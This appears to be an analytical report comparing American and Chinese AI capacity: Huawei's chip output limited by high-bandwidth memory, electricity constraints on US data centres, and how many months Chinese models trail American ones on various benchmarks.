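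In 2026, giving Huawei as much HBM as Nvidia would shrink the gap from about 200-fold to 2.7-fold, if SMIC could supply enough logic dies. In 2028, matching Nvidia's HBM supply would still leave a ninefold gap. This is because CXMT is expanding fast from a tiny base, with help from state funds, while Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later.

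Memory would still be the slightly larger problem in 2028. Huawei would produce about one million H100e that year, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. The gap would be smaller in memory bandwidth, at 32-fold, so the H100e figures understate how useful Huawei's chips will be for running models.

Smuggling could raise China's AI chip output a lot without closing the gap with Nvidia. In one Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it, and its output rises to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. At $15 a gigabyte, the smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible. Black-market prices are now far higher. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Shenzhen broker who put a single unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, at about $4,000, up from several hundred a year earlier. If a unit holds 24 gigabytes,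 the smuggled memory in Epoch AI's scenario would cost more than $400 billion at that price.

#### CXMT's progress

CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E by the end of 2026, but only 20 to 30% of its chips were usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Its memory also performed more like the older HBM3 in tests, according to Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*. Raising the share of usable chips from 25% to 70% would nearly triple output from the same number of wafers, so that share deserves as much attention as the number of factories. Mass production could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

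Chinese AI chips are also getting more expensive. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported that the 950DT cost more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) in September, 20 to 50% more than two months earlier. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, which would give the chip as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At the September price, it offers about half as much.

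Huawei nevertheless plans to launch its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). That is three quarters ahead of the old schedule, as Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, though Huawei also admitted that it can't meet demand.

An earlier launch does little to ease the memory shortage. Under its published plans, Huawei will double both the chip's speed and its memory, from 144 to 288 gigabytes, so each gigabyte of HBM will support no more compute than before. Citing a report by The Information based on anonymous sources, Stan writes that Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find their own memory.

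Other Chinese designers need the same scarce memory. The largest is probably Cambricon, which shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025. It has raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30%, and its latest sales fell short of expectations as supplies tightened. Epoch AI assumes Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as these rivals grow. If the rivals used the other 35% about as well as Huawei uses its share, China's total output from domestic HBM in 2028 would be about 1.5 million H100e, compared with one million from Huawei alone.

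### Packaging and software

Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each of the next two generations, for a fourfold gain by the Ascend 970 in late 2028. Denser transistors will provide only about a 1.2-fold gain. Most of the remaining 3.3-fold gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

China is relatively strong in packaging, because foreign chipmakers have outsourced this work to companies such as JCET and Tongfu for decades. But when a package fails, the memory in it is lost too. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages worked in 2024 and 2025, which would mean that one-fifth of the scarce HBM that reached the packaging line was wasted.

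Software determines how much of a chip's speed its owner can use. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with the 76% its specifications imply. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei's programming platform, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and that developers often call it unstable and poorly documented. The choice of software can affect speed more than a new generation of chips does. In one test on the same Nvidia rack, each chip produced 1,920 tokens a second with one program and 9,228 with another.

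Software may be the limit that China can overcome most quickly. Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and fix CANN's faults, and Huawei has published much of the code so that they can. Huawei's Ascend 950 also has hardware that supports CUDA's style of programming. Better software could make each Ascend chip more useful, but it wouldn't increase the supply of HBM.

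### Linking and stacking chips

Huawei's defenders say that comparing single chips misses the point. Liao, in *Huawei’s Interconnect Bet*, argues that large AI models run on systems of many chips, and that Huawei can make up for weak chips by joining more of them together with fast optical links. The best evidence is CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs. Liao compares it with a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips:

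| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 300 quadrillion | 180 quadrillion |
| HBM (terabytes) | 49.2 | 13.8 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 |

Huawei's system is 1.7 times as fast, but it needs more than five times as many chips and uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation. That could be a reasonable trade for a country with plenty of power, but it is much worse for one short of HBM, because the system holds 3.6 times as much HBM.

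The next version, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due at the end of 2026 and links up to 8,192 chips. Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's most competitive area, but notes that messages between distant chips in the SuperPoD pass through several layers of shared switches, which can become congested. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at once. The SuperPoD works best when software keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips, and Huawei has not published measurements of how well the software does this.

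Even a perfect network would not give Huawei more chips. Each of its SuperPoDs has the computing power of about 4,000 Nvidia H100s, so matching SpaceX's Colossus 2 would take about 275 SuperPoDs. Those would contain 2.25 million chips, 50% more than Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

Huawei's longer-term answer is *LogicFolding*, which stacks one layer of logic on top of another so that the same area holds more transistors. Some signals also travel a shorter distance because they move between layers instead of across the die. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre. By 2031 it hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process.

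AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and produce far more heat. With Epoch AI's example yields, two untested phone dies joined together would work about half the time (0.7 × 0.7), compared with about 1% of the time for two 800 mm² dies. Testing the dies before joining them would avoid much of this waste, and China can still import most of the equipment for joining them. But Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack logic in 2028, with transistors that are already about twice as dense.

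### Training on Chinese chips

Even if China makes too few chips to match American output, it could still have enough to train strong models. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek has since optimised its V4 model for Ascend and reportedly used the chips for some of the training, but neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has said which part.

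DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions for about four hours in July 2026, and a transcript soon leaked online. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. DeepSeek has not published the transcript, but Bloomberg reported that the company paused a fundraising round after the leak, which suggests that the transcript is at least partly genuine.

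Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, tests the four-to-one ratio against the chips' specifications and a model of their performance. The ratio is about right for running finished models, where one Nvidia GB300 does the work of roughly three to five Ascends. For training the largest models, Cunningham estimates that it does the work of eight to ten. He concludes that 16,000 Ascends could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of the fine-tuning that follows the main training run. The leak is not evidence that DeepSeek did the main run on Huawei chips.

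Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, makes a stronger claim. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The parameter count exaggerates the work, because the model uses only about 48 billion parameters for each token. The standard approximation for training compute is six operations per active parameter per token, and Meituan used about 35 trillion tokens:

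6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, so Cunningham thinks they were probably Ascend 910Bs. A 910B can perform 376 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 30% of that speed, and with 40% of the time lost to failures and delays, 50,000 of them would need about 34 days to finish the run. This makes the claim plausible, although Meituan hasn't disclosed how long the run took or how often chips failed.

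LongCat is weaker evidence that China can manufacture its own chips. If the chips were 910Bs, many could contain TSMC dies and Korean memory, which would make those chips Chinese only in design. The model also performs at about the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models.

Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 49 days to complete a larger run, on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3, compared with five days for the same number of GB300s. Developing such a model would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascends for much of a year, because the final run may account for a fifth or less of the total compute. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would be enough for three to six such projects, with none left to serve users. China can probably make enough chips to train some large models, but the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot still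 appear to save their Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

### What would prove the pessimists wrong

Epoch AI forecasts that if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in 2028 it will make AI chips equivalent to about one million Nvidia H100s (H100e), while Nvidia will make nearly 100 million H100e. Even at the extremes of the forecast's confidence intervals, the gap is more than 20-fold. The forecast would be clearly wrong if Huawei made more than about five million H100e that year with Chinese memory, which would take about five million chips as powerful as its Ascend 960.

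Catching up with the United States would require more. China has about one-seventh as much compute, so its share will start to recover only if it adds more than one-seventh as much as the United States does each year. If 72% of Nvidia's 2028 output went to the United States, matching its share of recent AI compute, China would need to add about ten million H100e that year. Google's and Amazon's own chips would raise that number, while imports would reduce how much of it Chinese factories had to make.

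CXMT's results should give an earlier indication. If its yields approach SK Hynix's 70% by the end of 2027, or if it reaches 100,000 HBM wafers a month a year ahead of schedule, the memory shortage will be ending sooner than the pessimists expect. A leading model trained entirely on chips with SMIC dies and CXMT memory would refute the narrower claim that Chinese hardware is unfit for the largest training runs, even if Huawei's total output were still only 1% of Nvidia's.

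## Whether electricity will limit American data centres

American developers can get far more AI chips than Chinese developers can, but they need electricity to run them. The United States generates plenty of electricity overall but struggles to deliver hundreds of megawatts to one site quickly. So far, this has delayed data centres and raised their cost without stopping them.

### The two power systems

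Yew and Wen report that China generated 10,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about a third of the world's output. American demand reached a record 4,195 terawatt-hours, according to EIA figures in Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*. In *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026), the IEA expects demand to grow by 5.5% in China in 2026 and by close to 2% in the United States. China's growth would be about 580 terawatt-hours, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

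Data centres are a bigger burden on the American electricity system than on China's. They accounted for around half of the growth in US electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. The agency's *Energy demand from AI* projects that American data centres will use 240 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2024, and Chinese ones 175 more. The American increase is nearly 6% of current US demand, while China's is less than 2% of its generation. About a year's growth in Chinese solar output could cover either increase. That output rose by at least 318 terawatt-hours in 2025, since Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* attributes to China more than half of a worldwide rise of 636.

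These projections start from uncertain estimates of current consumption. The Energy Institute estimates that all data centres used 788 terawatt-hours in 2025, while the IEA estimates 485, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*.

China is also building far more. The Chinese figures below come from official data in pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026), and the American ones from the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026):

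| Capacity added (gigawatts) | US, 2025 | US, planned for 2026 | China, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Solar | 27 | 43 | 315 |
| Wind | under 6 | 12 | 119 |
| Everything else | about 20 | 31 | about 105 |
| **Total** | **53** | **86** | **about 540** |

The Chinese total is the net increase implied by a 16.1% rise to 3,890 gigawatts. The tenfold gap overstates the Chinese lead in usable electricity, because solar and wind make up 47% of China's capacity but only 22% of its output. The American total is also inflated, because 15 of the 53 gigawatts are batteries, which store electricity rather than generate it. China plans to add 1,500 gigawatts from 2026 to 2030, or 300 a year, which would be much slower than in 2025 but still several times the American pace.

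A grid also needs a *reserve margin*, spare capacity above the highest demand it expects, to get through heatwaves and breakdowns. American margins are getting thin. PJM, the country's largest grid, stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. In 2025 it could not buy enough future capacity to meet its projected demand, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). PJM's suppliers paid $14.7 billion at auction for capacity, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, forecasts a shortfall in the summer of 2028. By contrast, Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030.

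The strain shows more in what Americans pay for reserves than in the price of electricity. The IEA found that average American wholesale electricity prices in the second quarter of 2026 were about the same as a year earlier, while a shortage of imported gas raised prices by more than 30% in Japan and the European Union. Even American households pay about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour on average, so the 40 cents that Baidu's finance chief quoted for parts of the United States, against five cents in Ningxia, is far from typical.

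### Why the solar figures disagree

The EIA counts 27 gigawatts of new American solar, but it includes only large plants and measures the ac power they can send to the grid. IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026) gives 43.2 gigawatts because it includes rooftop panels and measures all capacity in dc.

China's official count of new solar capacity is 315 gigawatts in ac, while IEA PVPS's preliminary estimate is 415 gigawatts in dc. Converting ac to dc explains part of the difference. But IEA PVPS added only about 65 gigawatts to the world total through such conversions, so at least 35 of the extra 100 gigawatts must have another cause. The most likely one is panels that builders had installed but not yet brought into service by the end of the year. China installed 9.6 times as much solar as the United States when both are measured in dc. Dividing China's official figure by the American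 dc figure gives 7.3, but that mixes ac and dc.

After its solar boom, China installed 72 gigawatts (ac) in the first half of 2026, 66% less than a year earlier, according to TaiyangNews' *CPIA* (2026), which reports data from the Chinese solar industry's association. TaiyangNews gives 197.85 gigawatts for the first half of 2025, which would make the fall 64%, but that figure seems to leave out the 14.36 gigawatts China added in June. Including June brings the 2025 total to 212 gigawatts and the fall to 66%.

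The first half of 2025 was an unusual period for comparison because China's guaranteed price for solar power expired on June 1, and developers rushed to beat the deadline, installing more than 92 gigawatts in May alone. Chinese installations in the first half of 2026 were still above the average for the same months of 2021 to 2024, and they exceeded the American total for all of 2025. The association had forecast 180 to 240 gigawatts for the year, according to PV Tech's *China to add 180-240GW of new solar PV capacity in 2026* (2026), so reaching the low end would require 108 gigawatts in the second half.

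American solar installations also slowed, to 7.8 gigawatts in the first quarter of 2026, 27% below a year earlier, according to an industry survey reported by PV Tech (2026). At that rate, the year's total would be 31 gigawatts, short of the 43 that developers of large plants had planned. The survey's forecasters expect annual additions to stay flat for five years despite the demand for power, and they blame slow permits.

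### How a data centre waits for power

A developer seeking a large grid connection in the United States must go through several stages, and each can delay the next.

1. The developer asks the utility or grid operator for a connection. Requests cost little and operators take them in order of arrival, so developers file speculative ones and sometimes request the same project in several places.
2. Engineers simulate the grid at its busiest with the new site attached, then quote a price for the upgrades it would need. If a developer withdraws, they may have to repeat the studies for everyone behind it. One wind farm's bill rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after it had already started operating.
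3. The utility orders equipment and builds the upgrades. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, and a new transmission line takes four to eight years.
4. Someone has to generate the extra electricity. New power plants have a queue of their own, in which the median wait grew from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. A gas plant may also wait about five years for its turbine.
5. Landowners and local governments have to accept the project. One transmission line needed the approval of 1,700 landowners.

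The queues for grid connections are enormous, but they overstate future demand. The IEA (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, reports that large users' requests in Texas grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026, compared with the state's record demand of about 85. Most of these projects will probably never be built. Works in Progress notes that applicants have withdrawn 72% of all American connection requests made since 2000, though serious applicants still have to wait behind the rest. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, the wait for power is up to seven years, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*.

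Wen Yonggang, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Yew and Wen that the United States doesn't make enough electrical transformers and depends heavily on imports, including from China.

### Ways round the queue

The quickest workaround is to generate electricity on site. When xAI's first Memphis data centre opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. For its second, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists about 1.3 gigawatts of generating capacity for the second site, and grid power only for the first.

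The IEA calculates that a data centre needs 30 to 70% more on-site gas capacity than its demand for a reliable supply, because turbines break down and need maintenance. AI computers also change their consumption abruptly. One recorded load jumped from six megawatts to 30 in a quarter of a second, while a small turbine needs about five minutes to go from start-up to full output. Batteries can supply the difference, and the IEA expects American data centres to have 10 to 12 gigawatts of them by 2030, in addition to their usual emergency backup.

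Smaller turbines based on jet engines arrive in 18 to 24 months, compared with 36 to 48 for large ones, but some cost over 50% more. The IEA expects on-site gas to cover only 6 to 13% of the growth in American data centre capacity to 2030. Developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the proposed projects.

*Flexible demand* could free much more power without any new plants. Utilities build a grid for its busiest hours, so much of it sits idle the rest of the time. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) cites an estimate that the existing American grid could supply 76 gigawatts of new data centres if they cut their annual consumption by 0.25%. That is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year, though the underlying study assumes mostly partial cuts spread over about 85 hours. A 1% cut would make room for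 126 gigawatts.

Google has agreed to cut its data centres' power use in Indiana and Tennessee when demand on the grid is high. But technology companies objected when PJM, a grid operator, proposed making such cuts compulsory if too few data centres volunteered. Epoch AI doubts anyone can be sure how the cuts would work at close to 100 gigawatts.

Solar is quick to build but helps mainly during the day. Ember found that in 2025 it met all the growth in American demand between 10am and 6pm, while coal and gas met most of the growth overnight. One proposal would power data centres in the Southwest from off-grid solar farms with batteries and backup gas, which might take about two years to build. Two gigawatts of panels would cover an area the size of Manhattan, but the Southwest has plenty of land. Even so, in December 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned gigawatt-scale data centre that would run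 mainly on solar.

### What has been delayed so far

Most of the evidence of delay is waiting times and complaints from executives. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. In March 2025, CSIS argued that the largest cloud companies could not find enough electricity even for the chips they already had. If so, some American chips were idle, and the country had less usable compute than its chips could provide.

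Local opposition has stopped more projects that can be identified. It helped block or delay 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to a count cited by the IEA. But residents also object to noise, water use and higher bills, so this total doesn't measure a lack of electricity.

xAI is the best-documented case of a company that could not get grid power, and it hardly slowed down. By Epoch AI's timeline, workers began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025. The site had 239 megawatts of IT power running that October and 946 by the following June, less than 16 months after the start. Huawei's Horinger campus, in a region with abundant electricity, took 34 months to go from cleared land to 170 megawatts. Colossus 2 did have a head start, because xAI began with an existing building.

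Other American sites have grown to a similar size. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, first with 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Abilene site, which had 824 megawatts. These are successful projects, though, and satellite images can't show data centres that developers abandoned because, for example, the utility quoted a seven-year wait.

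### Compute per megawatt

Chinese data centres need more electricity for the same computing power. Epoch AI's latest estimates for Horinger and Colossus 2 give:

Horinger: 81,000 H100e ÷ 170 megawatts ≈ 476 H100e per megawatt

Colossus 2: 1,112,000 H100e ÷ 946 megawatts ≈ 1,175 H100e per megawatt

Horinger therefore needs about 2.5 times as much power per unit of compute. Epoch AI inferred Horinger's compute from its power, so this ratio is not an independent measurement of Huawei's efficiency. But the specifications of Huawei's CloudMatrix system imply a similar ratio, with 2.3 times the power per unit of compute of Nvidia's racks. Bernstein's estimate that Chinese chips are a quarter as efficient looks too low for these two sites.

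The gap in arithmetic per watt between American and Chinese data centres is widening. Epoch AI expects a new building at Horinger in China, due in early 2028 with Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, to add computing power equivalent to 37,000 Nvidia H100 chips (H100e) on 135 megawatts, or about 274 H100e per megawatt. The planned expansion of Colossus 2 in the United States would provide about 1,217 per megawatt, more than four times as much. H100e does not account for the new chips' memory bandwidth.

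China could power data centres this inefficient if it had the chips. Matching the estimated 14.4 million H100e in the United States at Horinger's present efficiency would take about 30 gigawatts of IT power. With 40% more for cooling and other overheads, and average use of 70% of capacity, those data centres would consume about 260 terawatt-hours a year. That is 2.5% of China's generation and less than half of the growth expected in 2026.

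### Western hubs and direct solar supply

China's main policy for turning cheap power into computing is the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, under which companies have built in Horinger and elsewhere. China registered 42 clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors in 2025, according to the IEA, and a large upgrade to the fibre-optic network linking the western sites to users went into service.

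Some of the new sites buy electricity directly from nearby solar and wind farms. According to a caption in Xie's article, China started its first large project of this kind in May 2026 in Zhongwei, in the Ningxia region, with 500 megawatts of solar and another 1.5 gigawatts of wind planned. At 13% of capacity, the worldwide average for solar, the solar farm would supply a mean of about 65 megawatts. Ningxia is sunnier than average, but the panels alone could not run a site as large as Horinger. The planned wind farms would help more, because they also generate at night.

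After visiting China's AI hubs, Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, wrote on X that people there treated electricity as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). Finding customers and chips for the data centres has been harder. Chinese leaders, including President Xi, have warned against overinvestment in data centres, and developers have cancelled many projects. At the Horinger hub, only about 76% of the racks are reportedly in use. Cheap land and power encouraged local governments to build data centres faster than the country could fill them with good chips.

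### Months or years

CSIS considers power the binding limit on American AI and access to advanced chips a secondary concern for the largest cloud companies. Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects every future data centre to be "power-limited". Epoch AI disagrees, arguing that American power capacity stagnated for decades mainly because demand did, and that companies willing to pay for AI chips will also pay for electricity. It expects power problems to delay projects by months but not years.

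The cost part of this argument is convincing. If Colossus 2 runs at 70% of capacity and its cooling and other overheads add 40%, it uses about 8.1 terawatt-hours a year, which costs about $410 million at five cents per kilowatt-hour and $810 million at ten. The site's estimated capital cost of $35.8 billion, spread over five years, is $7.2 billion a year. Doubling the electricity price from five cents to ten would therefore raise the combined annual cost by only about 5%. Paying extra for fast turbines makes sense when the alternative is leaving billions of dollars' worth of chips idle.

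Epoch AI's case that there will be enough power is less secure. It assumes for the sake of argument that American AI will need 100 gigawatts by 2030, above its own range of 30 to 80, and lists three main sources:

- GE Vernova and Siemens alone plan to make more than 200 gigawatts of gas turbines by 2030. But American customers provide only 20 to 40% of their revenue, which suggests 40 to 80 gigawatts for the United States. Grid planners would count on about 80% of that at peak times, or 32 to 64 gigawatts, and data centres would get only part of it.
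- Solar installations at the 2024 rate would add 200 gigawatts in five years. Epoch AI divides this by five to allow for nights and clouds, leaving 40.
- Flexible demand could free 76 gigawatts or more.

If data centres got half of the gas and all of the solar, they would have 56 to 72 gigawatts. That covers most of Epoch AI's range, but reaching 100 gigawatts would depend on flexible demand, the least tested of the three. Gas is also arriving slowly. American developers planned to add only 6.3 gigawatts of it to the grid in 2026, and five years at that rate would add about 32 gigawatts, the bottom of the range above.

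Even a delay of months would also matter, because the world's AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If every American project slipped by six months while China's compute kept growing at that rate, the American lead would shrink from about 7:1 to 4:1. The lead would probably shrink less than that, because China's compute can't grow that fast without many more chips.

Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will also limit new AI servers to about 25 gigawatts a year worldwide through 2027. If 72% of them went to the United States, in line with its share of recent compute, it would need to power about 18 gigawatts of new servers a year, not counting cooling. If American data centres connect close to that amount in 2027, chips will be the tighter constraint, but if they connect much less while delivered chips sit unused, electricity will be, as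 CSIS argued.

Progress at individual sites will show sooner whether electricity is a limit. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 megawatts in early 2027, New Carlisle to reach 1,925 in 2028, and Microsoft's Wisconsin campus to reach 2,263 the same year. Delays of a few months would be consistent with its forecast, but not delays of a year or more in which the chips are ready and only the power is missing.

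## How far Chinese AI models trail, and how much compute explains

The best Chinese models trail the best American models on the market by two to eight months, depending on the test. That is a short lag for a country with about one-seventh as much compute as the United States. Chinese developers partly make up for having less compute by using their chips more efficiently and by learning from American models. Some tests also make the gap look smaller than it is.

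### The 2.7% gap

The most quoted figure for the gap is 2.7%, which Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, gave in March. The figure is based on scores from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores like chess players' Elo ratings. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the scores as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for Dola-Seed-2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese score.

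That percentage means very little, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink to 1.6% without a single vote changing. The scores are useful for predicting how often one model would beat the other:

probability that Claude wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters would prefer Claude to the Chinese model about 56% of the time. The difference in ability may be larger than that suggests, because many everyday questions are too easy to separate a good model from a better one. Voters also preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the cheaper GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), though OpenAI's mini models do quite a bit worse on some other tests.

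The AI Index compares the 2.7% gap with one of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The 2023 figures are differences in scores on standard tests, so they are not on the same scale as the 2.7%. Chinese models have caught up a lot since 2023, but these figures can't measure how much.

### Months behind

A lag in months is easier to interpret. Analysts take a Chinese model's score, find the first American model that reached it and compare the dates. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes this comparison. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a June model from Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu.

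Two other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. These estimates are a fair guide to the national gap because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

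| Scores from | Model | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---:|
| DeepSeek's own choice of tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| CAISI, cyber tests only | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 |
| Artificial Analysis, via Raschka | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3 |
| Artificial Analysis, via Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 |

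The first two rows describe the same model. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. A few of CAISI's tests show why:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
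| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 32% | 71% |

Both models score near the maximum on the mathematics test, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. PortBench is harder, and CAISI, which wrote it, has not published the tasks, so developers cannot train on them. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

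Keeping tests private generally seems to widen the measured gap. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that compares results on 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American models to be ahead, but it chose its tests before it saw any results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish.

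To combine its tests into one score, CAISI borrows a method from exam research called *item response theory*. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model (θ) and a difficulty for each task (δ):

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%. On Arena, Opus 4.6 led by only 39 points.

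The measured lag also depends on which dates are used. Raschka dates Kimi K3.1 Pro to November 4, when the Chinese developer Moonshot published its weights, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, and using that date would shorten the lag to 52 days. By December 3 no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

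### The leading models in December 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model, with 337 points on the Progress Index against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. In October it briefly came closer. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, another Artificial Analysis measure. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

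Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are roughly level on Epoch AI's index. By early December, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis changes its tests between versions of the index, so the October and December gaps may not be strictly comparable.

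DeepSeek's recent V4.1-Flash-1017 ranks below Kimi on the same index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and, according to Bloomberg, said it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Alibaba has not released the weights, so the open-weight comparisons leave it out.

These rankings cover only models that customers can use, and American developers have stronger ones they have not released. In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

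### Getting by with less

Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It considers three ways developers with so little compute could keep up.

Chinese developers can invent more efficient methods. DeepSeek found a way to compress the data that a model stores about earlier text, which saves memory. It also developed a way to grade several answers to a question against one another, so that it doesn't need a second model to judge them. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. But American developers have talented researchers too, and can copy anything that Chinese developers publish.

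Rivals can also work out what others did. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. A rival can decide where to spend its effort just from knowing that something is possible. It must still find out which details matter and then train a model, which might take another three months.

Distillation, or training on a better model's outputs, is the route that most favours the developer with less compute. DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller models, with these results:

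| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics (MATH) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

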